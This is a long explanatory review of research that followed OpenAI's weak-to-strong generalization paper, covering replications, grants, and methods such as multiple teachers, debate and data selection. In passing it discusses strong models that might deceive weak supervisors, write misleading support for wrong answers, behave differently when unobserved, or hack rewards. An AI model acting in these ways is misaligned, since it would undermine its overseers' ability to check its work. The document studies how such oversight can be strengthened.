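It measured performance by ROC AUC instead of accuracy. ROC AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen "yes" example higher than a randomly chosen "no" example, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It does not depend on the model's cutoff between "yes" and "no", but a PGR calculated from it is not directly comparable with OpenAI's.

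On four datasets, the teacher, student and ceiling all scored above 0.999, leaving no gap to recover. PGR was above 0 on the other 21. This is good evidence for the basic effect, since EleutherAI found it with models from two other companies and on nearly all of OpenAI's language tasks. EleutherAI's default training included the confidence loss, so this was not strictly a test of plain fine-tuning. But the confidence loss is unlikely to explain the result, because it made little difference when the group compared it with plain fine-tuning.

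EleutherAI estimated that pretraining compute grows with the square of a model's size, which would mean its student had used about 256 times as much compute as its teacher. In the OpenAI pair with the largest gap, the student had used about ten million times as much.

The group then tried to improve on plain fine-tuning. Like Burns and colleagues, it assumed that a pretrained student leans towards the true answers until training on weak labels overrides this, so most of the variants were ways to keep the student closer to its initial leanings:

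| Variant | How it works | Compared with plain fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence loss | Rewards the student for keeping to its own rounded answer | Better on 16 of 21 datasets, but possibly by chance |
| Entropy loss | Does the same without rounding the answer | No convincing improvement |
| Confidence window | Trains only on examples the student is unsure about | No convincing improvement |
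| Strong-to-strong training | The trained student relabels the data and a fresh copy learns from the new labels; the group did this twice | No consistent improvement |
| Probe predictions | A simple classifier reads the student's internal activations and answers the test questions itself | Worse overall, occasionally better |
| Probe relabelling | The student trains on the probe's labels instead of the teacher's | Worse overall, occasionally better |
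| Probe filtering | Removes examples where the probe disagrees most with the teacher, usually 10% of the data | Worse overall, occasionally better |

Of the variants, only the confidence loss showed any sign of a consistent benefit. EleutherAI's two statistical tests gave p-values of 0.135 and 0.079, meaning that if the loss had no typical effect, results at least this favourable would occur about 14% or 8% of the time. Researchers usually require less than 5%.

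EleutherAI's result is consistent with the paper. On OpenAI's chart, the loss also had little effect at the point where EleutherAI estimated its own pair of models would fall. The paper's large gains came from students at the scale of GPT-4, which EleutherAI's experiment could not test.

EleutherAI suggested that plain fine-tuning may already bring out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks, but the evidence for this is weak. The same model often did better when it trained on correct labels, and the experiment does not show whether those labels taught it something new or brought out what it already knew. The group also concluded that, because results varied so much between datasets, developers of a superhuman model would need some check more reliable than ordinary human judgement. This conclusion is better supported and agrees with Leike's.

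### Other tests of the basic effect

Weak-to-strong training can fail completely with very small models. *EnsemW2S* (2024), a paper on combining several weak teachers, tests EleutherAI's open Pythia models on QuaRTz, one of the datasets in OpenAI's paper. The teachers had 70 or 160 million parameters and the students up to 2.8 billion. With plain weak-to-strong training on a random split of the data, every student scored between 50.0% and 50.8%, about what guessing would give.

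This is only weak evidence against the effect, because the researchers ran the test once. Teachers this small may also have been close to guessing, which would leave almost nothing to learn from their labels. The result still points to a practical problem for groups with little computing power, because the small models they can train may be too weak for the experiment to work.

The image experiment was easier to repeat because AlexNet and the DINO models are public. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) reports higher accuracy for the larger DINO student than OpenAI's paper did. Its researchers trained a weighted combination of 100 simple classifiers on top of DINO instead of one, and said this was the only difference in the setup. But OpenAI's released code, which uses a single classifier, also beats the figure in OpenAI's paper for this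 student, by 2.4 percentage points, so the improvement may have another cause.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) repeats the image setup over five random divisions of the data, which shows roughly how much the results vary by chance. It also extends the experiment to ImageNet-C, a version of ImageNet with deliberately corrupted images.

### Who built on the code

Some later papers say they used OpenAI's code. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) states that its language experiments "largely reuse" it. The researchers used 28 weak teachers from many developers to train the same strong student, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen. Few groups would have attempted so many pairs if they had to build the training program first. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also builds on the code and its default settings, using GPT-2 and the 1.8-billion-parameter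 Qwen as weak teachers for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen. Its experiments all ran on one machine with eight A100 GPUs, which is expensive for a student but within reach of many university labs.

*Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024) may have reused OpenAI's code or only copied its settings. It trains its classification students with OpenAI's default batch size, learning rates and number of training passes.

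Shared settings make results easier to compare, but they also spread any weaknesses in the original choices. Burns and colleagues wrote in a code comment that the learning rates were "not particularly tuned" and worked "somewhat reasonably" with the default batch size. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* still used one of these rates for all 28 of its teachers, whose designs varied widely. A teacher may have scored badly because the rate didn't suit it, which would make the gap between it and the student look larger than it should.

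Later groups also wrote new code when they needed more than a classification experiment. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, came with a separate codebase for Anthropic's work with AI agents, although co-author Jan Hendrik Kirchner had helped write OpenAI's code.

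## Who took up the subject, and how much of that can be credited to the grants?

Researchers outside OpenAI began publishing on weak-to-strong generalization within two months of its paper, and new work was still appearing in October 2026. The grants paid for some of this research, but much of it would probably have happened without them. The earliest papers came out before OpenAI had chosen any grantees, and later groups more often thank other funders.

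### How fast the literature grew

The number of papers on weak-to-strong generalization would depend on which ones qualify, since many study a weak model guiding a strong one without following OpenAI's procedure. Counting the papers that specialists cite is one way to gauge the growth. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 30 papers on the subject besides OpenAI's own, and dates 9 of them to 2024, 20 to 2025 and 1 to 2026.

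Publication delays exaggerate the jump between 2024 and 2025. Yao and colleagues date two papers to 2025 that first appeared in 2024, *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* by Wu and Sahai and an October paper by Ildiz and colleagues. Moving both to 2024 changes the counts to 11 for 2024 and 18 for 2025.

Yao and colleagues published their review in May 2026, so the single paper it lists from that year doesn't show that interest had collapsed. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) came out in October. The review's list is also selective. Yao and colleagues were working on theory themselves, and they cite 16 of the 30 papers for theoretical results. A group that develops training methods would have chosen different papers.

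### Which groups did the work

Universities, many of them in the United States or China, led most of the research. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024), one of the first theoretical papers, came from Stanford and Microsoft Research. Wu and Sahai were at the University of California, Berkeley. Yao's co-authors worked at Renmin University of China, Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Tongji University and the National University of Singapore. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) came from researchers at New York University, Princeton and Shanghai Jiao Tong.

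Companies and nonprofits contributed less, at least to the theory. Microsoft researchers co-wrote some papers with academics, EleutherAI ran its replication, and Anthropic later used the problem to test AI agents.

Many of the academics were theorists, which is unusual for a subject that began as a safety experiment at a company. OpenAI's result was a puzzle they could try to explain. Charikar and colleagues called it "somewhat surprising" and asked whether they could prove that the student's error would be smaller than the teacher's. Burns had told machine learning researchers that the question was interesting apart from its importance for safety, and these theorists seem to have agreed.

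### Who received the grants

OpenAI does not appear to have published a list of recipients. Other funders of alignment research have been more open. Open Philanthropy gave about $15.7 million to alignment projects that used deep learning, and listed the recipients by name, institution and research direction. The UK government's AI Security Institute announced the first 60 awards from its Alignment Project, which OpenAI later joined as a partner.

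The closest thing to a list of the grants is the 2024 tax filing of OpenAI's nonprofit, which covers only about half of the advertised money. It lists organisations rather than the researchers who did the work, so it can't be used to match grants to papers.

Some universities announced grants their researchers had received, and the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago (TTIC), a graduate institute for computer science, gave the fullest account. According to TTIC's *Research Highlight* on Zhiyuan Li, he and Sanjeev Arora of Princeton jointly received a Superalignment Fast Grant in April 2024 to study weak-to-strong generalization. Li said they were researching its theoretical foundations and hoped to design new algorithms.

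TTIC also reported that OpenAI had funded 50 of 2,700 applicants, or fewer than 2%. These figures come from a recipient's employer, and OpenAI does not seem to have confirmed them publicly. If they are right and OpenAI spent the full $10 million, the average grant was $200,000. That could support a student or junior researcher for a year or two, but not a large laboratory.

In March 2025, eleven months after their award, Li and Arora and four colleagues released a paper on the subject of the grant, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu et al., 2025). It shows that the effect can occur in very simple networks and does not require a student like GPT-4. The timing, topic and authors all fit, so the grant probably contributed.

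Washington University in St. Louis reported in *OpenAI awards grant to improve machine learning models* that Chien-Ju Ho, an assistant professor, had received $133,000 from OpenAI to study when weak human supervision can improve a strong model. The university compared this with chess, where a lower-rated player may learn more from someone slightly better than from a world champion, whose games reach positions the learner will rarely see. The topic and the sum fit the Fast Grants, but the announcement does not name the programme.

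In September 2024, the University of Virginia announced an OpenAI grant to Yu Meng, also an assistant professor, in *UVA professor receives OpenAI grant to inform next-generation AI systems*. The release opens with OpenAI's view that superintelligence could be a decade away, which was also part of the company's case for the Fast Grants.

Grants for other kinds of research are harder to trace. One of the many contributors to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), a survey of technical questions that matter to people who regulate or oversee AI, thanks Stanford Data Science and "an OpenAI Superalignment grant". The contributor is identified by the initials RS. Governance was not one of the directions OpenAI had named, and the grant may have supported the researcher's other work. The survey is not part of the research on weak-to-strong generalization.

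No confirmed example of grant-funded work has turned up in interpretability, scalable oversight or honesty. OpenAI asked for proposals on all three, so it probably funded some. Any such grants may have produced valuable work that a study of weak-to-strong papers would miss.

### What the papers acknowledge

Acknowledgements offer a more direct test, since researchers usually thank their funders there. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) state in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that an OpenAI "Superalignment Fast" grant partially supported their project. Readers can compare their acknowledgements with those in the papers by Charikar and colleagues and by Dong and colleagues, and in three others: *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024), on whether strong models may deceive weak ones, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) and *Weak-to-Strong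 Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025).

| Paper | First appeared | Funders thanked |
|---|---|---|
| Lang and colleagues | May 2024 | OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants, the US National Science Foundation, a US defence fellowship for graduate students |
| Charikar and colleagues | May 2024 | Simons Investigator Awards |
| *Super(ficial)-alignment* | June 2024 | National Natural Science Foundation of China, Beijing Nova Program |
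| *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* | February 2025 | None |
| Dong and colleagues | February 2025 | Open Philanthropy, the US National Science Foundation, the US Department of Energy |
| *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* | May 2025 | Chinese state funds, Renmin University, sources linked to Alimama (Alibaba's advertising business) and Huawei |

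Only one of the six papers names the OpenAI grant. The sample is small and not random, so this does not mean that OpenAI funded a sixth of the literature. Researchers may also leave a funder out, and OpenAI's instructions to applicants did not mention acknowledging the grant.

The table is better evidence that researchers could start work on the subject without OpenAI's money. Four of the groups name only other funders, including government agencies in two countries and private philanthropies. Some of that funding was flexible. A Simons Investigator Award, for example, supports a scientist's research in general, so Charikar could turn to a new question without applying for a new grant.

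### What the dates rule out

OpenAI's timetable gave applicants an answer by 17 March 2024, so the grants cannot have paid for papers that came out much before then.

Guo and colleagues released *Vision Superalignment* in early February, while grant applications were still open. The paper applies weak-to-strong generalization to models that interpret images and proposes a new loss function for training the student. Later that month, Liu and Alahi released *Co-Supervised Learning*, which uses several specialised teachers instead of one. Both groups finished their papers within about ten weeks of OpenAI's announcement.

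Related work appeared just as quickly. In May, Charikar and colleagues cited four further papers in which a weak model guides a strong one, all released between December 2023 and mid-March 2024. *Superfiltering* uses a small model to select a larger model's training examples, and *Aligner* uses one to correct a larger model's answers. These methods differ from OpenAI's experiment, and some of the projects may have begun before it. The four papers show that other researchers were already working on closely related ideas when the grants opened.

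Later dates are much less informative. According to *OpenAI Superalignment Fast Grants*, a notice from the Australian university UTS, the project grants last one to two years, so grantees who started in spring 2024 might have published at any time up to 2026. The larger number of papers in 2025 would be expected if the grants had mattered, but also if academics without grants had read OpenAI's paper in early 2024, spent some months on a project and then waited for a conference to accept their work.

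The dates also raise doubts about how much the grant contributed to the paper by Lang and colleagues, which appeared in late May 2024, about ten weeks after OpenAI's deadline for answering applicants. A theoretical paper with experiments can take longer than that, so they had probably started before the money arrived. The grant may have helped them finish the project or continue with the subject, but it is unlikely to have given them the idea.

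Charikar and colleagues published their paper in the same month. Both groups were trying to explain mathematically why a student outperforms its teacher. Lang's group had an OpenAI grant, while Charikar's acknowledged only the Simons awards. Two papers are too few to measure the effect of a whole programme, but they suggest that theorists would have taken up the problem at around the same time without OpenAI's money.

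### Older research that carried over

Both groups could work quickly because machine learning researchers had studied imperfect teachers for decades. Several older lines of research turned out to be useful:

- **Self-training** dates back to at least 1965. A model labels new examples itself and then trains on those labels. This can improve the model even though some of them are wrong.
- **Co-training**, from 1998, uses two models that look at different information about the same example. One might classify a web page from its text and the other from the links pointing to it. Each supplies labels for the other, and because they tend to make different mistakes, both can improve.
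- **Knowledge distillation** trains a student on a teacher's outputs. The student is normally the smaller model, and the aim is to make a cheap copy of the teacher.
- **Weak supervision** replaces careful human labels with cheaper, less reliable ones, such as the combined output of several rough rules.

Distillation comes closest to OpenAI's experiment. Wu and Sahai describe weak-to-strong generalization as the reverse of the classic teacher-student arrangement. Charikar and colleagues point out that students had often outperformed their teachers, including students of equal size in work from 2018 and more powerful ones in work from 2020. But distillation often gives the student some correct labels as well as the teacher's. In OpenAI's experiment the student had only the weak teacher's labels, which made the result harder to explain.

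Charikar and colleagues also mention boosting, a technique from the 1990s that combines many weak classifiers into an accurate one. Its resemblance to weak-to-strong generalization is looser, because boosting requires the correct answers in order to train each new classifier with more weight on the examples earlier ones got wrong.

Lang and colleagues also adapted older mathematics, a theory that Wei and colleagues had developed in 2020 to explain self-training. It relies on the idea that similar examples usually have the same correct answer, so a student can use a teacher's correct labels to overrule the teacher's mistakes on nearby examples. Their paper, which OpenAI helped to fund, was thus one of those that drew most directly on older research.

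For some researchers, the new subject was close to their earlier work. Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, connect OpenAI's problem to the tradition of semi-supervised learning, weak supervision and self-training. Shin had already published on weak supervision in 2022. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) reformulates the problem as one of transfer learning, the study of how to use knowledge from one task on another.

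A position paper led by Tsinghua University, *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), went furthest by defining superalignment itself as learning from noisy labels in a scalable way when a task is too complex for human experts and the model is stronger than they are. This definition makes the problem familiar to anyone who has worked on unreliable data, but it leaves out much of what worried OpenAI, such as a model that behaves differently when it detects that nobody can check its work.

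Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the old problem of learning from noisy labels is harder with language models. A classification label is either right or wrong, but the error in a long written answer may lie in a single word, a passage or the whole response. Losses designed for noisy labels had also been of little help to OpenAI's own team. Newcomers could take concepts and proof techniques from the older research, but not a ready-made solution.

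### Why the subject spread

Researchers could start so quickly because they had older work to build on, but that doesn't explain the timing. Self-training had been around for almost sixty years, and the work with more powerful students for three. Something in December 2023 must have drawn attention to the problem.

OpenAI released the paper, the code and the call for applications together, so their effects are hard to separate. The experiment seems to have mattered most, because it gave researchers a surprising result and a procedure they could repeat in almost any setting. Two groups ran tests that did not require a large language model. Charikar and colleagues tested their theory on small simulated networks and on predicting the chemical properties of molecules. Dong and colleagues had models estimate people's ages from photographs, and trained only the final layer of each model.

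PGR also helped, because a newcomer could try an idea and get a single number that people elsewhere would understand. Dong and colleagues, for example, used it for their age estimates.

The released code was more useful to groups that trained language models than to theorists. Some of those groups reused it directly, while theorists often needed models simple enough to analyse mathematically and had to build their own experiments.

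OpenAI's reputation probably played a large part in drawing researchers to the subject, but its effect is the hardest to isolate. Many papers open with the example of GPT-2 supervising GPT-4, and researchers adopted OpenAI's terms for ideas that had older names. A similar paper from an obscure laboratory might have attracted far less attention, but the laboratory would also have lacked access to GPT-4, which made the result striking.

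The grants may still have influenced research that does not acknowledge them. If TTIC's figure is right, about 2,650 applicants were turned down. Each had described a project on aligning superhuman AI, and many had never worked on alignment before. Some may have carried out their projects with other money, in which case the call for applications led to research that the grants did not fund. Unsuccessful applicants have no reason to thank OpenAI in their papers, so only a survey of applicants could show how often this happened.

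## Which training methods did the new groups try, and how well did they work?

The new groups gave the student more teachers, helped the teacher before it labelled the examples, selected which examples to train on, or changed the training itself. Most of their papers report gains over plain fine-tuning, but the gains are often small, and in one case prompting the student well worked about as well as the full method. Most of the detailed scores date from 2024 and come from models such as GPT-2 and Llama 2, which are far less capable than those of 2026. The scores show how the methods compared with their baselines at the time, but they are weak evidence of how well the methods would work on current models.

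### Several teachers instead of one

No single person can judge everything a very capable model does, but a group of specialists might judge more of it. Liu and Alahi (2024) tested this idea on images in *Co-Supervised Learning*. Their method adapts the hierarchical mixture of experts, a 1990s technique that divides a problem among specialised models.

The teachers used AlexNet and the student used DINOv2, and the researchers trained only a final layer on top of each. One generalist teacher covered all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Then came three levels of specialists: two teachers with 500 classes each, four with 250, and eight with 125. The method works as follows:

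1. The student trains on the generalist's labels.
2. The specialists at the next level label the images. Each image goes to the specialist whose answer is closest to the student's current prediction.
3. A separate student trains for each specialist. The method keeps an image only if this student roughly agrees with both its teacher and the main student, meaning that the answers match to within the top three classes.
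4. The main student trains on the remaining images, and the process repeats with the next level.

The second step is needed because voting would fail. Only one of the eight specialists has learned the correct class for any given image, so the other seven would outvote it.

Liu and Alahi first measured how accurate the specialists' labels would be if someone who knew the correct answer chose the specialist. Accuracy rose by more than 5 percentage points each time the number of specialists doubled. When the student chose instead, it achieved about two thirds of this improvement. With eight specialists and the filtering step, the method beat a single teacher by more than 15% in PGR. On DomainNet, a collection of images in six styles such as sketches and paintings, using six specialists led to gains of 14% to 17%.

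Part of the gain comes from how the researchers divided the work. A specialist with 125 classes has a much easier task than a generalist with 1,000, and choosing the right specialist rules out seven eighths of the possible answers. Human expertise rarely divides so neatly, and a superhuman model might produce work that no specialist understands. Liu and Alahi said it was unclear whether their findings would carry over to language or reward modelling.

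General-purpose teachers gave smaller gains. Sang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning*, tried bagging, which trains several copies of a model on different random samples of the data and combines their answers. They used GPT-2 models on SciQ, the science questions from OpenAI's released code:

| Teacher | Teacher's accuracy | GPT-2 Large as student | GPT-2 XL as student |
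|---|---|---|---|
| One GPT-2 Small | 66.1% | 67.6% | 68.2% |
| 17 GPT-2 Small | 68.9% | 68.8% | 68.2% |
| One GPT-2 Medium | 69.4% | 71.7% | 73.0% |
| Seven GPT-2 Medium | 71.4% | 72.7% | 73.8% |

Seventeen small teachers together were 2.8 points more accurate than one, but the largest student did not improve and was slightly less accurate than its teachers. The test set had 2,000 examples, so chance alone could move any of these scores by about a point.

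Boosting, which trains the teachers one after another, did worse. By the third round of AdaBoost, the best-known form of boosting, the newest teacher was close to guessing, and the combined labels did not reliably improve the students. *EnsemW2S* also adapts AdaBoost, but for a different problem, in which teachers trained on easy tasks jointly supervise a student on harder ones.

### Helping the teacher before it labels

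Sang and colleagues had more success when the strong model helped the teacher. The teacher was a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen chat model, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model was both helper and student. For each question, the helper wrote relevant background knowledge, which the teacher read before deciding whether the proposed answer was correct.

This raised the teacher's accuracy from 67.6% to 74.9%, and the student's from 82.6% to 84.8%. Combining 11 such runs brought the teacher to 76.8% and the student to 85.1%. The student gained much less than its teacher, probably because the helper was the same base model as the student, so it supplied facts the student already contained.

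This kind of help is only safe if the strong model is honest, since it could write misleading background to support a wrong answer and the teacher might not notice. Debate is meant to address this by having two copies of the strong model argue opposite sides. Each can expose the other's errors, and the teacher only has to judge which case is better.

Debate did not help in the experiment by Sang and colleagues. The teacher's accuracy was 64.2% after one round and 66.7% after three, below the 67.6% it reached alone. The student finished at 82.2%, compared with 82.6% without debate. For example, the teacher rejected "hydrogen" as the answer to what organic chemistry is the study of when it saw the question alone, but accepted it after reading the arguments. Sang and colleagues suspected that the long text had confused such a small teacher model, and that the debaters, which had not been trained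 to follow instructions, had not fully understood their task.

Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, got a better result by training the weak model to use the arguments:

1. Copies of a strong pretrained model debate each question.
2. A small model trains on the correct labels, with the debate included as context.
3. The researchers combine several such small models, which makes better use of the debaters' long arguments.
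4. The combined models label data for the strong model, which trains on those labels.

This improved results on OpenAI's language benchmarks. The judge's training probably explains much of the difference from the earlier failure, since Sang and colleagues had used an ordinary chat model with no practice at judging debates. But the training needs questions with known answers, so the judge may be less reliable when the debaters argue about something nobody can check, which is where a human supervisor would most need help.

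Another method gives the weak teacher something shorter to read. In *Strong Empowered and Aligned Weak Mastered Annotation for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Li et al., 2025), the strong model writes a "fast-and-frugal tree" for each example, a simple decision tree made up of a short series of checks. The weak model picks the most informative checks and uses them to label the example. Experiments on six preference datasets supported the method. Preference data is a useful test because OpenAI's own methods had done worst on it.

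*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) examines how much debate a weak judge needs. It trains a model through reinforcement learning, with an AI judge's verdicts as the reward. In one experiment, the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its written reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. They compared a single answer, an answer followed by an opponent's reply, and the same exchange with a further response from the first debater. Each extra turn helped keep the weakened judge's verdicts accurate and improved the trained model's performance. With the normal judge, the third turn brought no advantage.

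The researchers called this a tentative positive sign for debate. It is consistent with the slight improvement between rounds that Sang and colleagues saw, but their judge was a small model that lacked knowledge, while the judge here was a capable model that was allowed less reasoning. A human supervisor could have either limitation.

The debate format may also matter. In Sang and colleagues' experiment, one debater always had to argue for the wrong side. *When does debate help a weak judge?* tests a format in which the critic can agree with the proposed solution, so it never has to attack a correct one.

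### Choosing the training examples

Another way to improve the student is to change which examples the teacher labels. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, Shin, Cooper and Sala argue that success depends on overlap density. This is the share of examples that contain both an easy pattern the teacher can use and a hard pattern only the student can learn.

Suppose the task is to decide whether product reviews are positive. The teacher only recognises words such as "great" and "terrible". The student could also learn from what the customer did, such as buying a second one or sending it back. Now take 100 reviews:

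- 40 contain only an obvious word. The teacher labels 36 correctly.
- 20 contain both an obvious word and a telling action. The teacher labels 18 correctly.
- 40 contain only a telling action. The teacher has to guess and labels 20 correctly.

The teacher labels 74 of the 100 reviews correctly. In the 40 reviews with only an action, its labels match what the action implies half the time, so the student can't learn anything about actions from them. In the 20 overlapping reviews, 18 of its labels match. The student can therefore learn what the actions mean from the overlapping reviews and apply it to the 40 where the teacher's labels were no better than chance. If it learned this perfectly, it would label 96 of the 100 correctly.

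If the 20 overlapping reviews had contained only obvious words, the teacher would still have scored 74, but the student would have had no useful labels for the actions and could not have done better than its teacher. So a teacher can be equally accurate on two datasets and still produce very different students.

Real examples aren't marked as easy, hard or overlapping, so Shin and colleagues estimate each example's type. They assume that the examples the teacher is least sure about contain only a hard pattern. They then compare the features of every other example with those of this group, and count the most similar as overlapping. They set both cut-offs using a statistical test for abrupt changes.

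They tested this with EleutherAI's pair of models on 19 datasets. For each dataset, they built training sets with different shares of overlapping examples, from none to all. Students generally improved as the share rose, though by varying amounts. With few detected overlaps, the student could do worse than its teacher, with a moderate number it did about as well or slightly better, and with many it approached the strong ceiling.

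This supports the explanation, though less firmly than it may seem. When a student fails to improve, the dataset may have too little overlap, or the method may have failed to find it. Nobody can observe the overlap directly in real data, so a bad result is not clear evidence against the theory. The experiments also sometimes mixed the effects of overlap and dataset size, because when few overlapping examples were available, a training set made up mostly of them had to be small.

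The more practical proposal is a method for choosing between sources of data. It samples each source, estimates its overlap density, and then draws mostly from the best one while still checking sources it has tried less often. In one test, the choice was between a source with 90% overlap and one with 10%. Averaged over 20 runs, the method produced better students than random sampling on Amazon Polarity and DREAM, but Shin and colleagues do not expect it to do so on every dataset. They had built the two sources with their own detection method, and real sources would probably differ much less.

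A simpler approach is to discard doubtful labels. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) describes asking the teacher each question in several different wordings. If the answers vary, the method drops the example or gives it less weight. This beat the baselines on four datasets and could also work with human labellers. However, examples with inconsistent answers are often difficult, so a strict filter may leave the student with little practice on hard problems.

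### Written solutions in mathematics

OpenAI's confidence loss does not suit mathematics, where a solution can take many forms and go wrong at any step. In *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning*, Yang, Ma and Liu (2024) developed a method for such problems, with Llama 2 70B as the student.

In the first stage, the teacher writes a solution to each training problem. The student writes its own after seeing four of the teacher's solutions as examples. The method keeps only the problems where both reach the same final answer, since two different models are less likely to agree on a wrong one. The student then trains on both sets of solutions to those problems.

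In the second stage, the student solves each problem several times. If one answer appears often enough, for instance in at least 60% of attempts, the method treats it as correct. It then pairs a solution that reaches this answer with one that doesn't, and one of the two always comes from the teacher. The student trains to prefer the solution that reaches this answer.

GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, gave the largest gains. The teacher for these scores was Gemma 2B, a small Google model:

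| Method | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Teacher alone | 25.2% |
| Plain fine-tuning on all the teacher's solutions | 29.0% |
| Four of the teacher's solutions in the prompt, no fine-tuning | 56.5% |
| Four carefully selected examples in the prompt, no fine-tuning | 64.1% |
| First stage, both sets of solutions, two rounds | 56.0% |
| First and second stages | 64.5% |

Yang and colleagues emphasise that the first stage beat plain fine-tuning by 27 points. But the student did just as well without any fine-tuning when its prompt contained four of the teacher's solutions, so most of this improvement came from avoiding the damage that plain fine-tuning did. The second stage improved the student further, but carefully selected examples in the prompt worked nearly as well. Yang and colleagues note that selecting good examples is difficult when nobody knows which solutions are correct.

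The teacher's solutions still helped in the second stage. With Llama 2 7B as the first-stage teacher, accuracy fell by 0.2 points when the second stage used only the student's own solutions, but rose by 3.6 points when it also used the teacher's solutions with the same training algorithm.

Results were weaker on MATH, a set of competition problems. Plain fine-tuning with Gemma 2B left the student at 10.0%, below its teacher's 11.6%, so there was no weak-to-strong generalization. The full method brought it to 16.0% with one preference-training algorithm, but only 11.6% with another. On the hardest problems, the best version beat the same model trained on correct solutions, so this "strong ceiling" is not a true upper limit in mathematics. This is possible because the student only learns what to imitate from correct solutions, while in the second stage it also learns which mistakes to avoid.

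The newer Llama 3 70B already showed most of its ability on GSM8K and MATH when given examples in the prompt, and further training barely helped or made it worse. The researchers therefore moved to OlympicArena, a harder set of problems, with Llama 3 8B as the teacher. Plain fine-tuning got 12.5% of the 313 test questions right and the full method got 15.7%, a difference of only ten questions.

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-Strong Generalization?*, report one of the highest scores in mathematics. They tested their method on two model families and two benchmarks, and it reached a PGR of up to 100% on some models. A PGR of 100% means that the student matched its strong ceiling, but as the MATH results show, it may still have had room to improve.

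### A new loss for images

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Superalignment*, adapted the confidence loss for image classifiers. OpenAI's version gives the student's own answer the same weight for every example once training has warmed up. Guo and colleagues wanted the weight to depend on how confident the student was about each image, and proposed this formula:

β(x) = exp(CE(f(x), f̂(x))) / [exp(CE(f(x), f̂(x))) + exp(CE(f(x), f̂_w(x)))]

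Here β(x) is the weight on the student's own answer for image x, f(x) is the student's set of probabilities, f̂(x) is its top answer and f̂_w(x) is the teacher's. CE is cross-entropy, which for a definite answer is minus the logarithm of the probability the student gives it. The formula therefore simplifies to:

β = p_w / (p_s + p_w)

where p_s is the probability that the student gives its own top answer and p_w is the probability that it gives the teacher's.

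The formula appears to do the opposite of what the researchers intended. Suppose the student gives 0.8 to its own answer and 0.1 to the teacher's. Its own answer gets a weight of 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11, and the teacher's gets 0.89. The more confidently the student disagrees, the more weight the teacher's answer gets, and the student's own answer can never get more than half. The formula may contain a sign error that isn't in the researchers' code, in which case the results would come from a different loss.

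On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, Guo and colleagues tested five pairs of models in which the student saw only the teacher's labels. Their loss function beat OpenAI's with all five pairs, but only by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points.

They also report that students surpassed the same models trained on the full set of correct labels. In the CIFAR-100 tests, this happened only when the student received the correct labels along with the teacher's. All five students fell short when trained on the teacher's labels alone. The result with both sets of labels could be useful for building better image classifiers, but it doesn't show what a student can learn when nobody has the correct answers.

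### Preference training for chat models

Lyu, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *MACPO*, worked on the kind of training that companies use for chat models. Their student was Llama 2 70B, and the teachers were three models with seven or eight billion parameters. Unlike in OpenAI's experiment, the teachers also learned from the student:

1. The teachers start from good example answers, and the student starts from the teachers' answers.
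2. The researchers also train deliberately bad versions of every model, beginning with examples of bad behaviour.
3. In each round, the teachers answer a set of requests. For each request, the student learns to prefer the answer that it finds least surprising over one from its own bad version.
4. Each teacher learns to prefer the student's answer over one from the teacher's own bad version. The process then repeats with the improved models.

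Good examples always come from another model, because a model that keeps training on its own output can deteriorate. Bad examples come from a bad version of the model being trained, because they contain the mistakes that model would most naturally make.

The teachers and the student both improved in helpfulness and harmlessness, according to automatic measures and human raters. Using more teachers let the student keep improving for more rounds.

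Because the teacher and student learn from each other, this setup is a less exact stand-in for human supervision. A teacher that repeatedly learns from its student may come to share the student's errors and then be unable to correct them. Selecting answers that the student finds unsurprising has a related weakness, since such answers are often sensible but may also fit the student's existing errors.

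### Why the scores cannot be ranked

It would be natural to line these methods up and choose the best, but they were tested under very different conditions:

| Source | Teacher and student | Task | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Alahi | AlexNet and DINOv2 | Image classification | PGR with a single teacher |
| Sang and colleagues | Qwen 1.8B and 7B, or two sizes of GPT-2 | Science questions | Accuracy with an unaided teacher |
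| Shin and colleagues | Qwen1.5 0.5B and Llama 3 8B | 19 language datasets | Accuracy with less overlap in the data |
| Yang and colleagues | Several small models and Llama 2 70B | Mathematics | Accuracy with plain fine-tuning |
| Guo and colleagues | Pairs of image classifiers | Image classification | Accuracy with other losses |
| Lyu and colleagues | Three small models and Llama 2 70B | Chat | Automatic and human ratings |

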